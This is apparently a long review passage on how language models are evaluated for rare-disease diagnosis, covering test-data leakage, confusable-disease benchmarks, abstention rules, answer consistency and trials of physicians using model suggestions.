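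| Model | RareArena | MIMIC-IV notes | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.7% | 29.2% | −12.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.9% | 38.1% | −6.7 |
| RareDxR1 (Qwen version) | 55.5% | 49.0% | −6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.2% | 42.7% | −1.5 |
| Doubao 1.5 Thinking Pro | 43.7% | 44.6% | +0.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 32.7% | 40.3% | +7.7 |
| Baichuan-M1 14B | 31.9% | 45.4% | +13.5 |
| DeepSeek-Distill 14B | 25.8% | 39.8% | +14.1 |

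The three small general and medical models in the last rows did much better on the hospital notes, while GPT-4o did much worse. One possible explanation is that the 590 hospital patients have only 239 diseases between them, while the 1,025 RareArena patients have 637. If the hospital diseases are better known, knowing obscure ones helps a large model less there. Another possible explanation is that the large models remember more of the published cases.

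### Have the models already read the cases?

Every RareArena case is public and may be in the training data of a model trained on PubMed Central. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes training on a test's input alone from training on the input together with its answer. A case report contains both the input and the answer, and often names the disease in its title. Nguyen and colleagues rated 18 of the 19 results in their review at high risk of bias from leaked test data.

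A model can fairly use what it learned about geleophysic dysplasia from case reports, as a doctor would. Its score is inflated only if it recognizes the particular patient. There are three main ways to check for this.

The first is to compare cases from before and after the model's training. Publication dates are not always reliable for this. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) collected 1,372 skin-disease reports dated 2025 or later and found that 96 (7%) had appeared earlier, for example as preprints. Models also give different answers to the same case on different runs, so *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) averaged 20 runs per case before comparing older and newer *New England Journal of Medicine* cases.

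The comparison also needs cases from before and after the cutoff. All the case studies in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)* come from books published between 2020 and 2023. Every tested model could have trained on them, so the paper rightly calls a date test uninformative. Using only new cases avoids that problem for a while. *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (2025) kept only reports from July 2024 onward, which suited the models of early 2025, but models from 2026 could have trained on those reports.

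*DiagnosisArena* (2025), a benchmark of cases from medical journals, tested directly for leakage by comparing accuracy across ten years of publication dates. Accuracy showed no clear trend, apart from a slight drop in 2024 for Baichuan-M1, and the paper concludes that leakage did not distort the results. That conclusion is too strong, because if a model could have read the cases from nearly all of those years, its accuracy would be flat whether it had memorized all of them or none. The newest cases are the informative ones, and the researchers left out 2025 because it had too few.

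Nguyen and colleagues flagged every result for leakage except the one from MAC Medline, whose case reports all date from after 2022. Models score about twice as high on RareBench, which may be partly due to leakage, but RareBench's repeated, well-described diseases may also contribute.

A second approach is to alter the case. If the boy's lenses were displaced and his windpipe normal, Weill–Marchesani syndrome would become more likely. A model that still answered geleophysic dysplasia might be remembering the original report. Researchers can also ask a model to continue a case word for word, as *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* does with psychiatric cases. As with the exam questions, this detects only verbatim memory. RareArena's cases are also reworded, which makes exact recall less useful, but a model may still remember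 the diagnosis.

The third approach is to use private records, which works best when the public and private cases come from the same source. For *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical safety benchmark, researchers released 30% of the cases and kept the rest private. They then built two cheating systems, one with the public answers in its prompt and one trained on them. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly lower on the private ones. Such a gap is good evidence of leakage because little else differs between the two sets.

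In most comparisons between published cases and private hospital records, the patients, the diseases, the completeness of the notes and often the grading differ too. RaDaR's hit@5 ranged from 48.1% at a Singapore hospital to 84.1% at Xijing, and none of those records was public. Because scores can vary this much among private records, a lower score on them than on published cases doesn't prove that the model had memorized the published cases.

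gpt-oss-120b listed the right disease in its first five diagnoses for 62.1% of the Peking Union patients and 38.4% of RareArena's screening cases, but its higher score on the private records doesn't rule out leakage either. DeepSeek-R1 scored 61.8% on the same hospital records. The hospital admitted these patients between September 2024 and July 2025 and has not released their records, so the models can't have memorized them. Leakage may still raise scores on published cases, by an amount nobody has measured, but models can diagnose many rare diseases in patients whose records were not in their training data.

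## GraphRareBench and selective prediction: confusable diseases and when to abstain

A model can have a high hit@10 score even when a lookalike disease ranks above the true one and the doctor has no way to tell the model's good first answers from its bad ones. *GraphRareBench* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often lookalikes outrank the true disease. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang and colleagues) studied when a system should withhold its first answer because it is probably wrong.

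### How GraphRareBench builds a case

GraphRareBench, released in July 2026, has 2,365 synthetic cases, one per disease. A program makes each case from the disease's HPO profile. It takes up to four findings and replaces nearly all of them (97.7%) with the next broader HPO term, so *focal-onset seizure* becomes *seizure*. This coarsening keeps software from matching the findings to the profile they came from, but it also removes information.

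The method under test receives the findings and a fixed list of candidate diseases, which always includes the true one, and has to rank the whole list. In the 237 test cases, the list has a median of 69 diseases, about five of which are "hard confounders", meant to be easy to mistake for the true disease. Guo and colleagues picked them with a graph that links diseases to findings, genes and disease groups. A disease can qualify if it shares many findings with the true one, belongs to the same family or Mondo group, has the same or a related causal gene, or has a similar name. For the boy with geleophysic dysplasia 2, acromicric dysplasia would be an obvious choice, because changes in *FBN1* cause both.

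The benchmark also keeps evidence records that trace the links between diseases, findings and genes to their sources. In some tests the model receives this evidence or can search for it, and the researchers can check what it retrieved before answering.

Two diseases can be close in the graph and still be easy to tell apart. Changes in *FBN1* also cause Marfan syndrome, but people with Marfan syndrome are typically tall, so a doctor would be unlikely to confuse it with the boy's disorder. The program also missed some lookalikes because it searched for each test case's confounders only among the 237 test diseases. Diseases that share a gene are kept in the same part of the data, but a lookalike with a different gene is more likely to be among the 1,892 training diseases.

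### How often a lookalike comes first

The benchmark's main new measure is target-over-confounder accuracy (ToC). If *H* is the set of hard confounders in a case, then

ToC = (1/|*H*|) Σ 1[ rank(true disease) < rank(*h*) ]

where the sum runs over the confounders *h* in *H*. A random order would average 50%.

Suppose the boy's list has five hard confounders. A model ranks acromicric dysplasia first, Weill–Marchesani syndrome second and the true disease, geleophysic dysplasia 2, third, with the other three confounders further down. The true disease ranks above three of the five confounders, so ToC is 60%, while the case counts as a full success under both hit@3 and hit@10.

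The table shows results on the 237 test cases. HPO similarity is a simple comparison of findings. RAG2D and PPP are small ranking programs that the team trained on other GraphRareBench cases, using 21 measurements from the graph.

| Method | hit@1 | hit@10 | ToC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1.3% | 17.3% | 53.2% |
| HPO similarity | 7.2% | 38.4% | 88.7% |
| Exomiser | 16.0% | 68.4% | 74.8% |
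| LIRICAL | 35.9% | 79.3% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 11.0% | 57.0% | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with evidence summaries | 7.2% | 54.9% | 77.2% |
| RAG2D | 46.4% | 96.6% | 89.8% |
| PPP | 59.5% | 97.5% | 91.6% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranked the true disease in its top ten for 135 of the 237 cases (a hit@10 of 57%). In 59 of those 135 (43.7%), it ranked at least one hard confounder above the true disease. It therefore placed the true disease in the top ten and above every labelled hard confounder in only 32% of all cases. Even PPP, the best ranker, put a hard confounder above the true disease in 22.1% of its hits.

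Some of these errors might not matter to a doctor. Four broad findings can fit two diseases equally well, and no doctors took the test, so nobody knows how much of the confusion is avoidable. The order of the two diseases also matters less when both lead to the same genetic test, as acromicric dysplasia and geleophysic dysplasia 2 do.

ToC can also be misleading without hit@k. HPO similarity ranked the true disease above nearly as many confounders as the trained rankers did, yet it placed the true disease outside the top ten in 62% of cases. Almost all the diseases ranked above the true one must have been ordinary candidates, so the supposedly hard confounders weren't especially hard for this method.

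The evidence summaries helped DeepSeek tell similar diseases apart but didn't help it find the right disease in the full list. More specific findings mainly helped it find the right disease in the full list. When DeepSeek got the original terms instead of the coarsened ones, its hit@10 rose to 65.4%, while its ToC rose only to 71.1%.

In a separate test, two models could search for evidence and had to rank only the true disease and its hard confounders. DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranked the true disease first in 54.0% of cases and Agents-A1 in 58.2%, and their overall ranking performance did not differ significantly. However, DeepSeek retrieved evidence linking the true disease to the patient's findings in 93.7% of cases, compared with 37.6% for Agents-A1. Agents-A1 wasn't necessarily guessing in the other cases, because it looked up general disease profiles almost twice as often as DeepSeek. But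 a correct ranking doesn't guarantee that the model checked the disease against the patient's findings.

### What a supplied list changes

A fixed list makes answers easy to score. Each candidate has an identifier, so researchers don't need ontology mapping or an LLM judge. Every confounder also has a rank, whereas if a model writes its own list of ten diseases and leaves out acromicric dysplasia, researchers can't tell whether it rejected that disease or never considered it.

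The drawback of a candidate list is that the model no longer has to recall the disease's name and can rely on the right answer being listed. A much longer list would only make lucky guesses less likely, because it would still include the name.

Neither study asked a language model to rank thousands of diseases. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, the language models get a patient's findings and name five diseases in their own words, with a confidence for each. Software then links those names to OMIM. Only the team's own ranking program scores all 8,553 OMIM entries that have an HPO profile.

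A candidate list doesn't guarantee a high score either. DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranked the right disease first in 11.0% of the GraphRareBench cases, where it had about 69 names to choose from, and for 16.6% of the published patients in the earlier phenopacket test, where it had no list. The cases are too different for a fair comparison, but more informative findings may well have helped the model more than a list did.

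### Accuracy on the rarest diseases

In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang and colleagues grouped patients across 780 diseases by the prevalence Orphanet lists for their disease. Of these patients, 4,780 have ultra-rare diseases, which affect fewer than one person in 100,000. Another 1,167 have less-rare diseases, and 4,427 have diseases with no usable prevalence figure. The language models and Exomiser ran on a random sample of 2,000 patients, 939 of whom have ultra-rare diseases.

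| System | hit@1, less rare | hit@1, ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 40.6% | 4.3% |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 37.4% | 3.7% |
| Baichuan-M2 32B (medical) | 46.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.5% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| The team's ranking program | 31.4% | 25.6% |
| Exomiser (ranking genes) | 21.2% | 13.3% |

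The small models do about as well as DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the less-rare diseases and far worse on the ultra-rare ones. The drop looks larger in the table than it should because 405 of the 1,167 less-rare patients have one well-known disease, neurofibromatosis type 1. If each disease counts equally, the scores of the eight small general and older medical models in the main comparison fall by a factor of two to six, instead of nine to 25.

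Name matching doesn't explain the low scores. The linking software was worse at recognizing unfamiliar names for ultra-rare diseases, but even a very generous correction for this raises the best of the eight only to 11.6%.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro came close to matching the ranking program, and the difference could be due to chance. The comparison slightly favors the model because it failed to finish 90 of the 939 ultra-rare cases, and those were harder than average. The program's score already excludes profile entries whose only source was the patient's own case report.

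Both methods depend on a few informative findings. When the team deleted the most informative 30% of each patient's findings, the program's score on ultra-rare diseases fell from 25.6% to 16.6%, and the score of DeepSeek-V4-Pro without reasoning fell from 18.6% to 5.6%. A patient at a first visit may well lack those findings.

### Answering only some patients

A system with low accuracy could still be useful if it answered only when it was likely to be right and passed the other patients on for review. This is called selective prediction. *Coverage* is the share of patients for whom the system gives an answer, and *selective error* is the share of those answers that are wrong.

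Suppose there are 100 patients, and a strong model's first answer is right for 20 of them. A weak model is right for five.

| Rule | Answered | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model answers everyone | 100 | 20 | 80 | 100% | 80% |
| Strong model answers its ten most confident cases | 10 | 7 | 3 | 10% | 30% |
| Weak model answers ten, with perfect confidence scores | 10 | 5 | 5 | 10% | 50% |

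The strong model cuts its error from 80% to 30%, but it also withholds 13 correct answers. The weak model has only five correct answers to give, so at least half of any ten it gives will be wrong. In general, if a model is right for a fraction *p* of all patients and answers a fraction *c*, then

selective error ≥ 1 − *p*/*c*

whenever *p* is smaller than *c*. Better confidence scores can't get around this limit, because they only change which answers the model gives.

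On ultra-rare diseases, even the best of the eight small models would be wrong at least 54% of the time at 10% coverage, however well its confidence scores ranked its answers. The models' actual confidence scores perform much worse than this limit. Qwen2.5-14B was wrong for 82% of the patients it was most confident about, who made up 16% of the total. Llama 3.1 8B gave 92% of patients its highest confidence and was wrong for 95% of them. If the correct diagnosis only has to be among the first five answers, four of the eight models could in principle be right half the time.

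Stronger models can make better use of abstention. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning, answered only the 10% of ultra-rare cases where it was most confident, about 79% of its answers were right, but the other 90% of patients would still need a diagnosis. The accuracy figure is somewhat inflated because many answers had the same stated confidence and the team broke ties in the model's favour.

### One confidence score for two decisions

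Ranking software gives every disease a score, and developers commonly use the top score as a measure of confidence. Jiang and colleagues point out that it has to serve two decisions. One is whether the first disease is correct, so that the system should endorse it. The other is whether the right disease is anywhere among the candidates. An invented example shows why one number may not do for both:

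| Patient | Top score | Second score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: many findings, two diseases fit well | 60 | 59 | 1 |
| B: few findings, one disease fits well | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| C: disease missing from the catalogue | 9 | 1 | 8 |

Patient A has the highest top score only because a long record gives every disease more chances to match. The first answer for B is safer than the one for A, and the larger gap between B's top two scores reflects that. But C has the same gap as B, and only C's low top score suggests that no disease in the catalogue fits.

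The algebra is short. If each disease's score is *b* + *r*, where *b* is the same for every disease in that patient's ranking and *r* depends on the disease, the gap is

(*b* + *r*₁) − (*b* + *r*₂) = *r*₁ − *r*₂

and *b* drops out. That helps when *b* mostly reflects the length of the record. It hurts when *b* carries information about whether any disease fits.

The gap worked much better for deciding whether to endorse the first disease. Among the tenth of ultra-rare patients with the largest gaps, the team's ranking program was right for 81.0%, compared with 45.8% among the tenth with the highest top scores. Exomiser was right for 29.0% of the tenth with its largest gaps, about twice its overall 13.3%. Its top score could not be used to select a tenth because 228 patients tied at the cutoff.

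The team couldn't test the other decision on patients because the right disease was always in the catalogue. Instead, it used a task in which software must find a relevant abstract for each scientific claim, and hid a quarter of the abstracts. The results are given as AUROC, the probability that a case whose answer is "yes" scores higher than one whose answer is "no" (0.5 equals chance).

| Decision | Top score | Gap |
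|---|---|---|
| Is the first abstract relevant? | 0.753 | 0.833 |
| Is any relevant abstract left? | 0.717 | 0.680 |

This supports the argument, but it comes from a text search. No one has tested whether diagnostic software could recognize a patient whose disease isn't in its catalogue.

The 81.0% is also unreliable because the same curators wrote many of the patient records and disease profiles. Under a stricter correction for this overlap, the most confident tenth was right only 12.3% of the time. That correction is probably too harsh. On three RareBench collections from unrelated groups, the program ranked the right disease first for 23.0% of patients with ultra-rare diseases overall, close to its usual score, though the figure ranged from 0% to 54% between collections.

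The gap rule accepted the first answer for 200 of the 2,000 sampled patients, and 58 of those answers were wrong. The paper's ethics statement says that 73.0% of the errors point to the causative gene, but in its appendix only four of the 58 do. The 73.0% seems to be the share of all 200 answers that had the right gene, counting the 142 correct diagnoses and those four errors. By the appendix's grading, 41 of the 58 errors named an unrelated disease.

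The rule also endorsed no answers for the 217 patients with one or two recorded findings, because the gap tends to grow with the number of findings. The program's first answer was right for 19.4% of these patients, not far below the 24.0% for patients with eight to eleven findings. People at a first visit, or in clinics that record little detail, would therefore rarely get an endorsed answer.

### Asking the same model again

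A doctor could also ask a model the same question several times and trust an answer that doesn't change. ReMedQA tested whether answers stay the same when the format changes, but even an identical prompt can produce different replies because models generate text partly at random.

In the largest test on rare diseases, models chose a medical specialty rather than a diagnosis. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Initial-Visit Specialty Triage in Rare Diseases Using Large Language Models*, gave 14 models 629 cases, 451 of them adapted from RareBench. Each model answered every case five times, choosing from 30 specialties. Its consistency on a case was the share of runs that gave its most common answer, so three answers of neurology and two of ophthalmology would give 60%.

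Claude Opus 4.5 was the most consistent model, at 96.5%, and the most accurate, at 71.4%. Llama 3.1 8B was the least consistent, at 77.9%. Claude was wrong in 28.6% of runs but departed from its usual answer in only 3.5%, so it gave its usual answer in at least seven out of eight wrong runs, and asking again would rarely have exposed the mistake.

Consistency is probably lower when models write their own diagnoses, since they have far more than 30 possible answers. Bridges, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Computerized diagnostic decision support systems*, asked GPT-4 for a ranked differential on 201 cases, five times each. Its hit@10 stayed between 69% and 72%, but in each repeat, the correct diagnosis had a different rank from the first run in about 60% of cases. The score stayed level because the correct diagnosis moved up in about as many cases as it moved down. The prompt may have included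 suggestions from Isabel Pro, another diagnostic program (the paper is unclear on this), in which case GPT-4 was partly reordering a list.

Newer models can also vary a lot. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* (2026) scored replies to 54 cases on a 15-point scale, with three runs per case. GPT-5.1 had a middling average but was by far the least stable model, and its score on one case varied by 11 points. The same model was 94.0% consistent in the specialty test, so consistency on one task is a poor guide to consistency on another.

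Some systems vary less between runs. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RareCollab*, ran their gene-ranking system five times and measured instability as 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of runs that rank the right gene in the first *k*. If three of five runs do, instability is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%. RareCollab's instability averaged 9.3% for first place and 2.0% for the first ten. It uses DNA and RNA data, which are less ambiguous than symptoms.

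Repeating a question more often doesn't make stability a good sign of accuracy. Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, ran each prompt 100 times on 518 free-response exam questions and 90 patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network. They could compare stability with accuracy only for GPT-4 on the exam questions, and found no significant link for four of five prompts. Their measures cover the whole reply, so two replies with similar reasoning but different diagnoses could count as consistent.

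In *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026), a small model, Qwen3-8B, answered each MedQA question eight times. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions and were wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). On expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

The team then searched for evidence against each unanimous answer and asked the model again. The model changed 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones. When this challenge was combined with a check of whether the eight explanations supported each other, the system could answer 55% of the unanimous questions with an error rate of 9.0%. The error rate was 13.4% when it answered all of them, so the improvement is modest given that nearly half go unanswered.

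Agreement between two different methods may be a better sign that an answer is right than a model's agreement with itself. For the patients with ultra-rare diseases in *One Score, Two Decisions*, agreement between a language model and the ranking program predicted whether the model's first answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.92 across six models.

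## Doctors using the models: a randomized trial and two clinical studies

A doctor can ignore a model's good suggestion or accept a bad one, so a model's own score doesn't show how well doctors will diagnose with it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave some of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 on top of their usual reference sources. The physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes that GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above the physicians without it. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors in a later trial did improve, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but doctors working with the AI again weren't clearly better than the AI alone.

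Those trials weren't about rare diseases, where doctors know less and so have more to gain.

### The RaDaR trial

RaDaR, the rare-disease model from the earlier comparisons, has 32 billion parameters. Its developers started from a small general reasoning model and trained it in two stages. In the first, it learned to imitate reasoning that a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, had written about the training cases. Two thirds of these cases were synthetic. To make each one, a program sampled findings from a disease's profile, made a few vaguer and added some misleading ones. GPT-4o wrote these up as a patient's history without being given the disease's name, then was given the name and corrected the history. In the second stage, RaDaR answered the same case several times, and the training favored the reasoning that had led to a correct diagnosis.

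In January 2026, Haichao Chen and colleagues recruited 84 physicians in internal medicine, pediatrics and neurology from 28 hospitals. Each received five cases from a pool of 50 rare-disease patients at Peking Union, with the text cut off before the diagnosis or any decisive test. The physicians first diagnosed the cases unaided. They were then randomly assigned to review the same cases with either web search alone or web search and RaDaR. Two reviewers graded the answers without knowing each physician's group.

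| | Web search only | Web search and RaDaR |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians who finished | 40 | 36 |
| Correct, unaided | 11.5% | 13.3% |
| Correct, with help | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| Minutes per case | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Share of wrong answers given with high confidence | 27.1% | 65.9% |

With help, the RaDaR group scored 21.4 points higher (95% confidence interval 11.2 to 31.7), or about one more correct diagnosis in every five cases.

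The analysis leaves out the eight physicians who didn't finish. The team randomized physicians in pairs, so each group probably started with 42, and six of the eight would have been assigned to RaDaR. The imbalance can't explain the result, because even if all six had got every case wrong, the RaDaR group would have averaged 42.4%.

The scoring is a bigger worry. A "closely related" disease counted as correct. The paper also describes the outcome as a single final diagnosis in the methods but as a differential that includes the right disease in a figure caption. If the reviewers accepted lists, a physician could have been marked correct by copying RaDaR's list.

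Physicians could use RaDaR however they liked, but the paper doesn't describe what they saw on the screen. RaDaR produces both a ranked list and its written reasoning, so they probably saw both. The trial can't show which one helped. It also can't show that training on rare diseases made RaDaR more useful than an ordinary chatbot, because the control group wasn't allowed to use any language model. On Peking Union records, the general model gpt-oss-120b came within five points of RaDaR.

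RaDaR users were also much surer of their mistakes. They made fewer wrong diagnoses than the control group (51% of cases against 72%) but more confident wrong ones (33% against about 20%). The published percentages correspond to 60 confident wrong diagnoses in 180 cases for the RaDaR group and 39 in 200 for the control group. In a clinic, a doctor who feels sure of a wrong diagnosis may not order the test that would correct it.

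### Whether RaDaR's scores predicted the benefit

Given the full records of Peking Union patients, RaDaR included the right disease in its first five answers for about two thirds of them, roughly twice the share it achieved from a list of findings. Physicians using it on cases from the same hospital were right 49.4% of the time. The paper doesn't report RaDaR's own score on the 50 trial cases, but if it was also about two thirds, the physicians passed over a correct suggestion in at least one case in six. The phenotype-only score would have been a poor predictor of the trial result regardless, because the physicians had the patients' full text.

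A trial of one model can't show that models with higher benchmark scores help doctors more. That would require a trial that randomly assigns doctors to several models of different ability.

There is evidence that gains on benchmarks can mostly disappear in harder cases. *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (Nguyen, Gray and colleagues, 2026) introduces liteOdyssey, a set of written instructions and database tools that guide a general model through a diagnosis. On 1,243 public cases from LIRICAL and Phenopacket Store, it raised hit@1 from 26.5% to 59.3%. On 515 patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, whose cases are unusually difficult, an adapted version raised hit@1 only from 16.7% to 20.4%. The databases may also contain findings from the public patients' own case reports, which would help liteOdyssey on those cases, just as the same circularity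 helps the ranking tools. No doctors used liteOdyssey in either test.

Haichao Chen and colleagues also checked whether RaDaR could have helped doctors suspect the right disease earlier. They used the records of 113 patients who had visited two Beijing hospitals several times before anyone suspected their disease, and had RaDaR list up to ten diagnoses for each visit. For 61% of the patients, RaDaR listed the right disease before the doctors first suspected it. One patient had 16 years of fatty overgrowth on the left side of the body and negative genetic tests. RaDaR suggested the correct disorder, PIK3CA-related overgrowth, for the first visit, while the doctors considered it at the fourth.

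RaDaR's average lead was 1.9 months. The paper also reports this as 50% of the time patients spent at the hospital before anyone suspected their disease, but that figure averages each patient's percentage, so short waits count as much as long ones. The total months of lead divided by the total months of waiting is about a third. All 113 patients had a rare disease, and the analysis doesn't count RaDaR's wrong suggestions. A doctor at the time would have had up to ten suggested diseases at every visit and no way to know which one to pursue.

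### Rare blood diseases

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, tested seven models on 158 unpublished admission records from West China Hospital in Chengdu, covering nine rare blood diseases. The prompt asked for the ten most likely diagnoses and, unlike RareBench's, didn't mention that the disease was rare. OpenAI's o1-preview did best, with a hit@10 of 70.3% and an MRR of 0.577. All seven did poorly on four diseases that tend to affect several organs, such as AL amyloidosis, in which an abnormal protein builds up in the body. Those patients' records also contained fewer telltale terms.

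Yu and colleagues ran every case five times. GPT-4o's lists changed the most between runs, with a Jaccard index of 0.152, which for two lists of ten means fewer than three names in common. The team concludes that more accurate models tend to be less stable, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the exception, but the evidence is weak. GPT-4o was the least stable model but only fifth in accuracy. The rank correlation between accuracy and instability, calculated from the published orderings, is 0.43, which could easily be chance with only seven models.

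In the second phase, 28 physicians from the hospital diagnosed five cases each. They answered once from the record alone, again after seeing ten suggestions from o1, and a third time after reading its reasoning. The suggestions improved their scores significantly, and the reasoning added little. However, the physicians always saw the reasoning last, when there may have been less room for improvement.

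Doctors just out of residency and senior doctors from other specialties improved, while the blood specialists did not. After seeing the list, the four experience levels no longer differed significantly. But each level had only seven physicians, so the study could have missed a fairly large difference.

Nobody in this study made a second attempt without the model, so the study can't show how much physicians would have improved without it. In the RaDaR trial, physicians who had only web search improved from 11.5% to 28.0% on their second attempt, a gain of 16.5 points. The RaDaR group gained 36 points, so nearly half of its improvement would probably have happened without RaDaR.

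Specialists did improve in another study, *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), in which 42 orthopedic physicians were given 40 short cases, each with a different disease. After they saw a model's suggestions, accuracy rose from 42.2% to 68.8% among mid-level physicians and from 58.7% to 83.3% among senior ones. The model was one of three that had each diagnosed 90% of the cases correctly. This study had no control group either, and the physicians saw the same cases twice in one day. But they couldn't look anything up in between, so the suggestions probably account for most of the gain. The cases were tidied-up symptom descriptions, which are probably easier for a model than hospital records.

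### When the suggestion is wrong

When o1's list lacked the right disease, the physicians in the blood study usually failed to improve, and some did worse. The odds ratio for failing to improve was 45.9, with a confidence interval from 6.2 to 5,868. This is weaker evidence of harm than it looks, because it counts unchanged answers together with worse ones. A list that omits a disease can't suggest it to a doctor who hasn't thought of it, so a lack of improvement is expected. The physicians rated these lists low, but only after learning the true diagnosis, so the ratings don't show that they had noticed the error.

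A 2025 trial in Pakistan is better evidence because the researchers planted the errors themselves. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the design, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarizes the trial. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI and could choose to consult GPT-4o on six invented cases. For half of them, the advice on three cases contained serious errors. Their average score was 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others, according to a newsletter by Patel. Because both groups could use AI, the trial can't show whether either would have done better without it, though Patel attributes the lower score to using AI. If the groups did equally well on the three cases where both got sound advice, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 23 percentage points.

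Citations can make wrong advice harder to resist. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 physicians answered medical questions, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a model's help. When the model's advice was correct, physicians who had been wrong adopted it 77% of the time with a supporting citation and 34% without one. When the advice was incorrect, physicians resisted it 35% of the time with a citation and 92% without one. The researchers didn't assign citations at random, so the cited answers may have been more persuasive in other ways.

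These rates help explain why the same model could help a beginner and hurt a specialist. Let *d* be the share of cases the doctor gets right alone and *m* the share the model gets right. Let *a* be how often a doctor who is wrong adopts correct advice, and *b* how often a doctor who is right gives in to incorrect advice. If the doctor's errors and the model's are unrelated, the model's help changes the doctor's accuracy by

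(1 − *d*) × *m* × *a* − *d* × (1 − *m*) × *b*

The table applies the rates from the study of citations to a model that is right 60% of the time.

| Doctor's accuracy alone | Change, advice without citations | Change, advice with citations |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | +17 points | +35 points |
| 80% | +2 points | −12 points |

A beginner starts with fewer correct answers than a specialist, so there are fewer that a model's mistakes can lead the beginner to change. The same reasoning applies to the senior orthopedic physicians, who had missed about four cases in ten and whose model was rarely wrong.

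Real effects are probably less extreme. Doctors and models tend to find the same patients difficult, which leaves fewer cases where one can correct or mislead the other. Experienced doctors may also give in to the model less often. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists saw mammogram ratings that supposedly came from an AI. When the rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. However, judging an image is a different task from choosing among named diseases.

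Doctors may not learn to distrust a bad system either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians treat a series of invented patients whom an AI had wrongly labeled as more or less sensitive to a drug. The physicians struggled to learn from results that contradicted the labels. In *How AI Is Speeding Up the Diagnostic Odyssey for Rare Diseases*, Vinas told Spichak (2026) that an AI's errors may be harder to detect in rare diseases because the evidence is poorer. Confirming a diagnosis can also take years, so a doctor may get little feedback on whether a suggestion was right.

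### Re-examining 376 unsolved cases

The study closest to clinical practice ended with confirmed diagnoses in real patients. In June 2026, researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI reported in *NEJM AI* that they had used OpenAI's o3 Deep Research to re-examine 376 cases that specialists had failed to solve. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) gives the results:

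| Group | Cases | Diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 100 | 10 |
| Neuromuscular disease | 61 | 4 |
| Sudden unexpected death in childhood | 200 | 2 |
| Early psychosis | 15 | 2 |
| Total | 376 | 18 (4.8%) |

This result is not phenotype-only, because the model received a filtered table of each patient's genetic variants along with the patient's HPO terms and sometimes a doctor's notes. The table showed how rare each variant was, its likely effect and, usually, whether the parents had it. Such a table works much like a candidate list, because the model mainly has to decide which of the listed variants explains the findings. In at least one case, the model went beyond the table. It inferred a deletion on chromosome 22 from a run of poor-quality readings in a child with psychosis and heart and immune problems, and later sequencing confirmed it.

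At least two team members also reviewed each candidate the model proposed, and a diagnosis counted only after a certified laboratory had confirmed the variant. The 4.8% is therefore the combined result of the model, the reviewers and the laboratory.

Doctors elsewhere had already made seven of the 18 diagnoses, but these were missing from the team's records. The other 11 were new and made up 2.9% of the cases. The seven rediscoveries are still useful as a check, since the model reached the known answer without having it in the file. One of the patients, Kyra, had waited nearly 20 years for a diagnosis of her muscle disease.

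The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the 18 a team would have found by reviewing the same files again without the model. Geneticists keep linking new genes to diseases, and OpenAI notes that other re-examinations of heavily reviewed cases also solve a single-digit percentage of them.

The researchers didn't measure the number of false leads per diagnosis. They processed about 21 cases for each diagnosis, or 34 for each new one, but these ratios don't show how many leads were false, because the model could propose more than one convincing lead for a case or none. Reviewers could use the model's confidence to choose where to look first. In tests on solved cases, confidence averaged 85.6 out of 100 when the model was consistently right and 42.1 when it was wrong or gave no answer.

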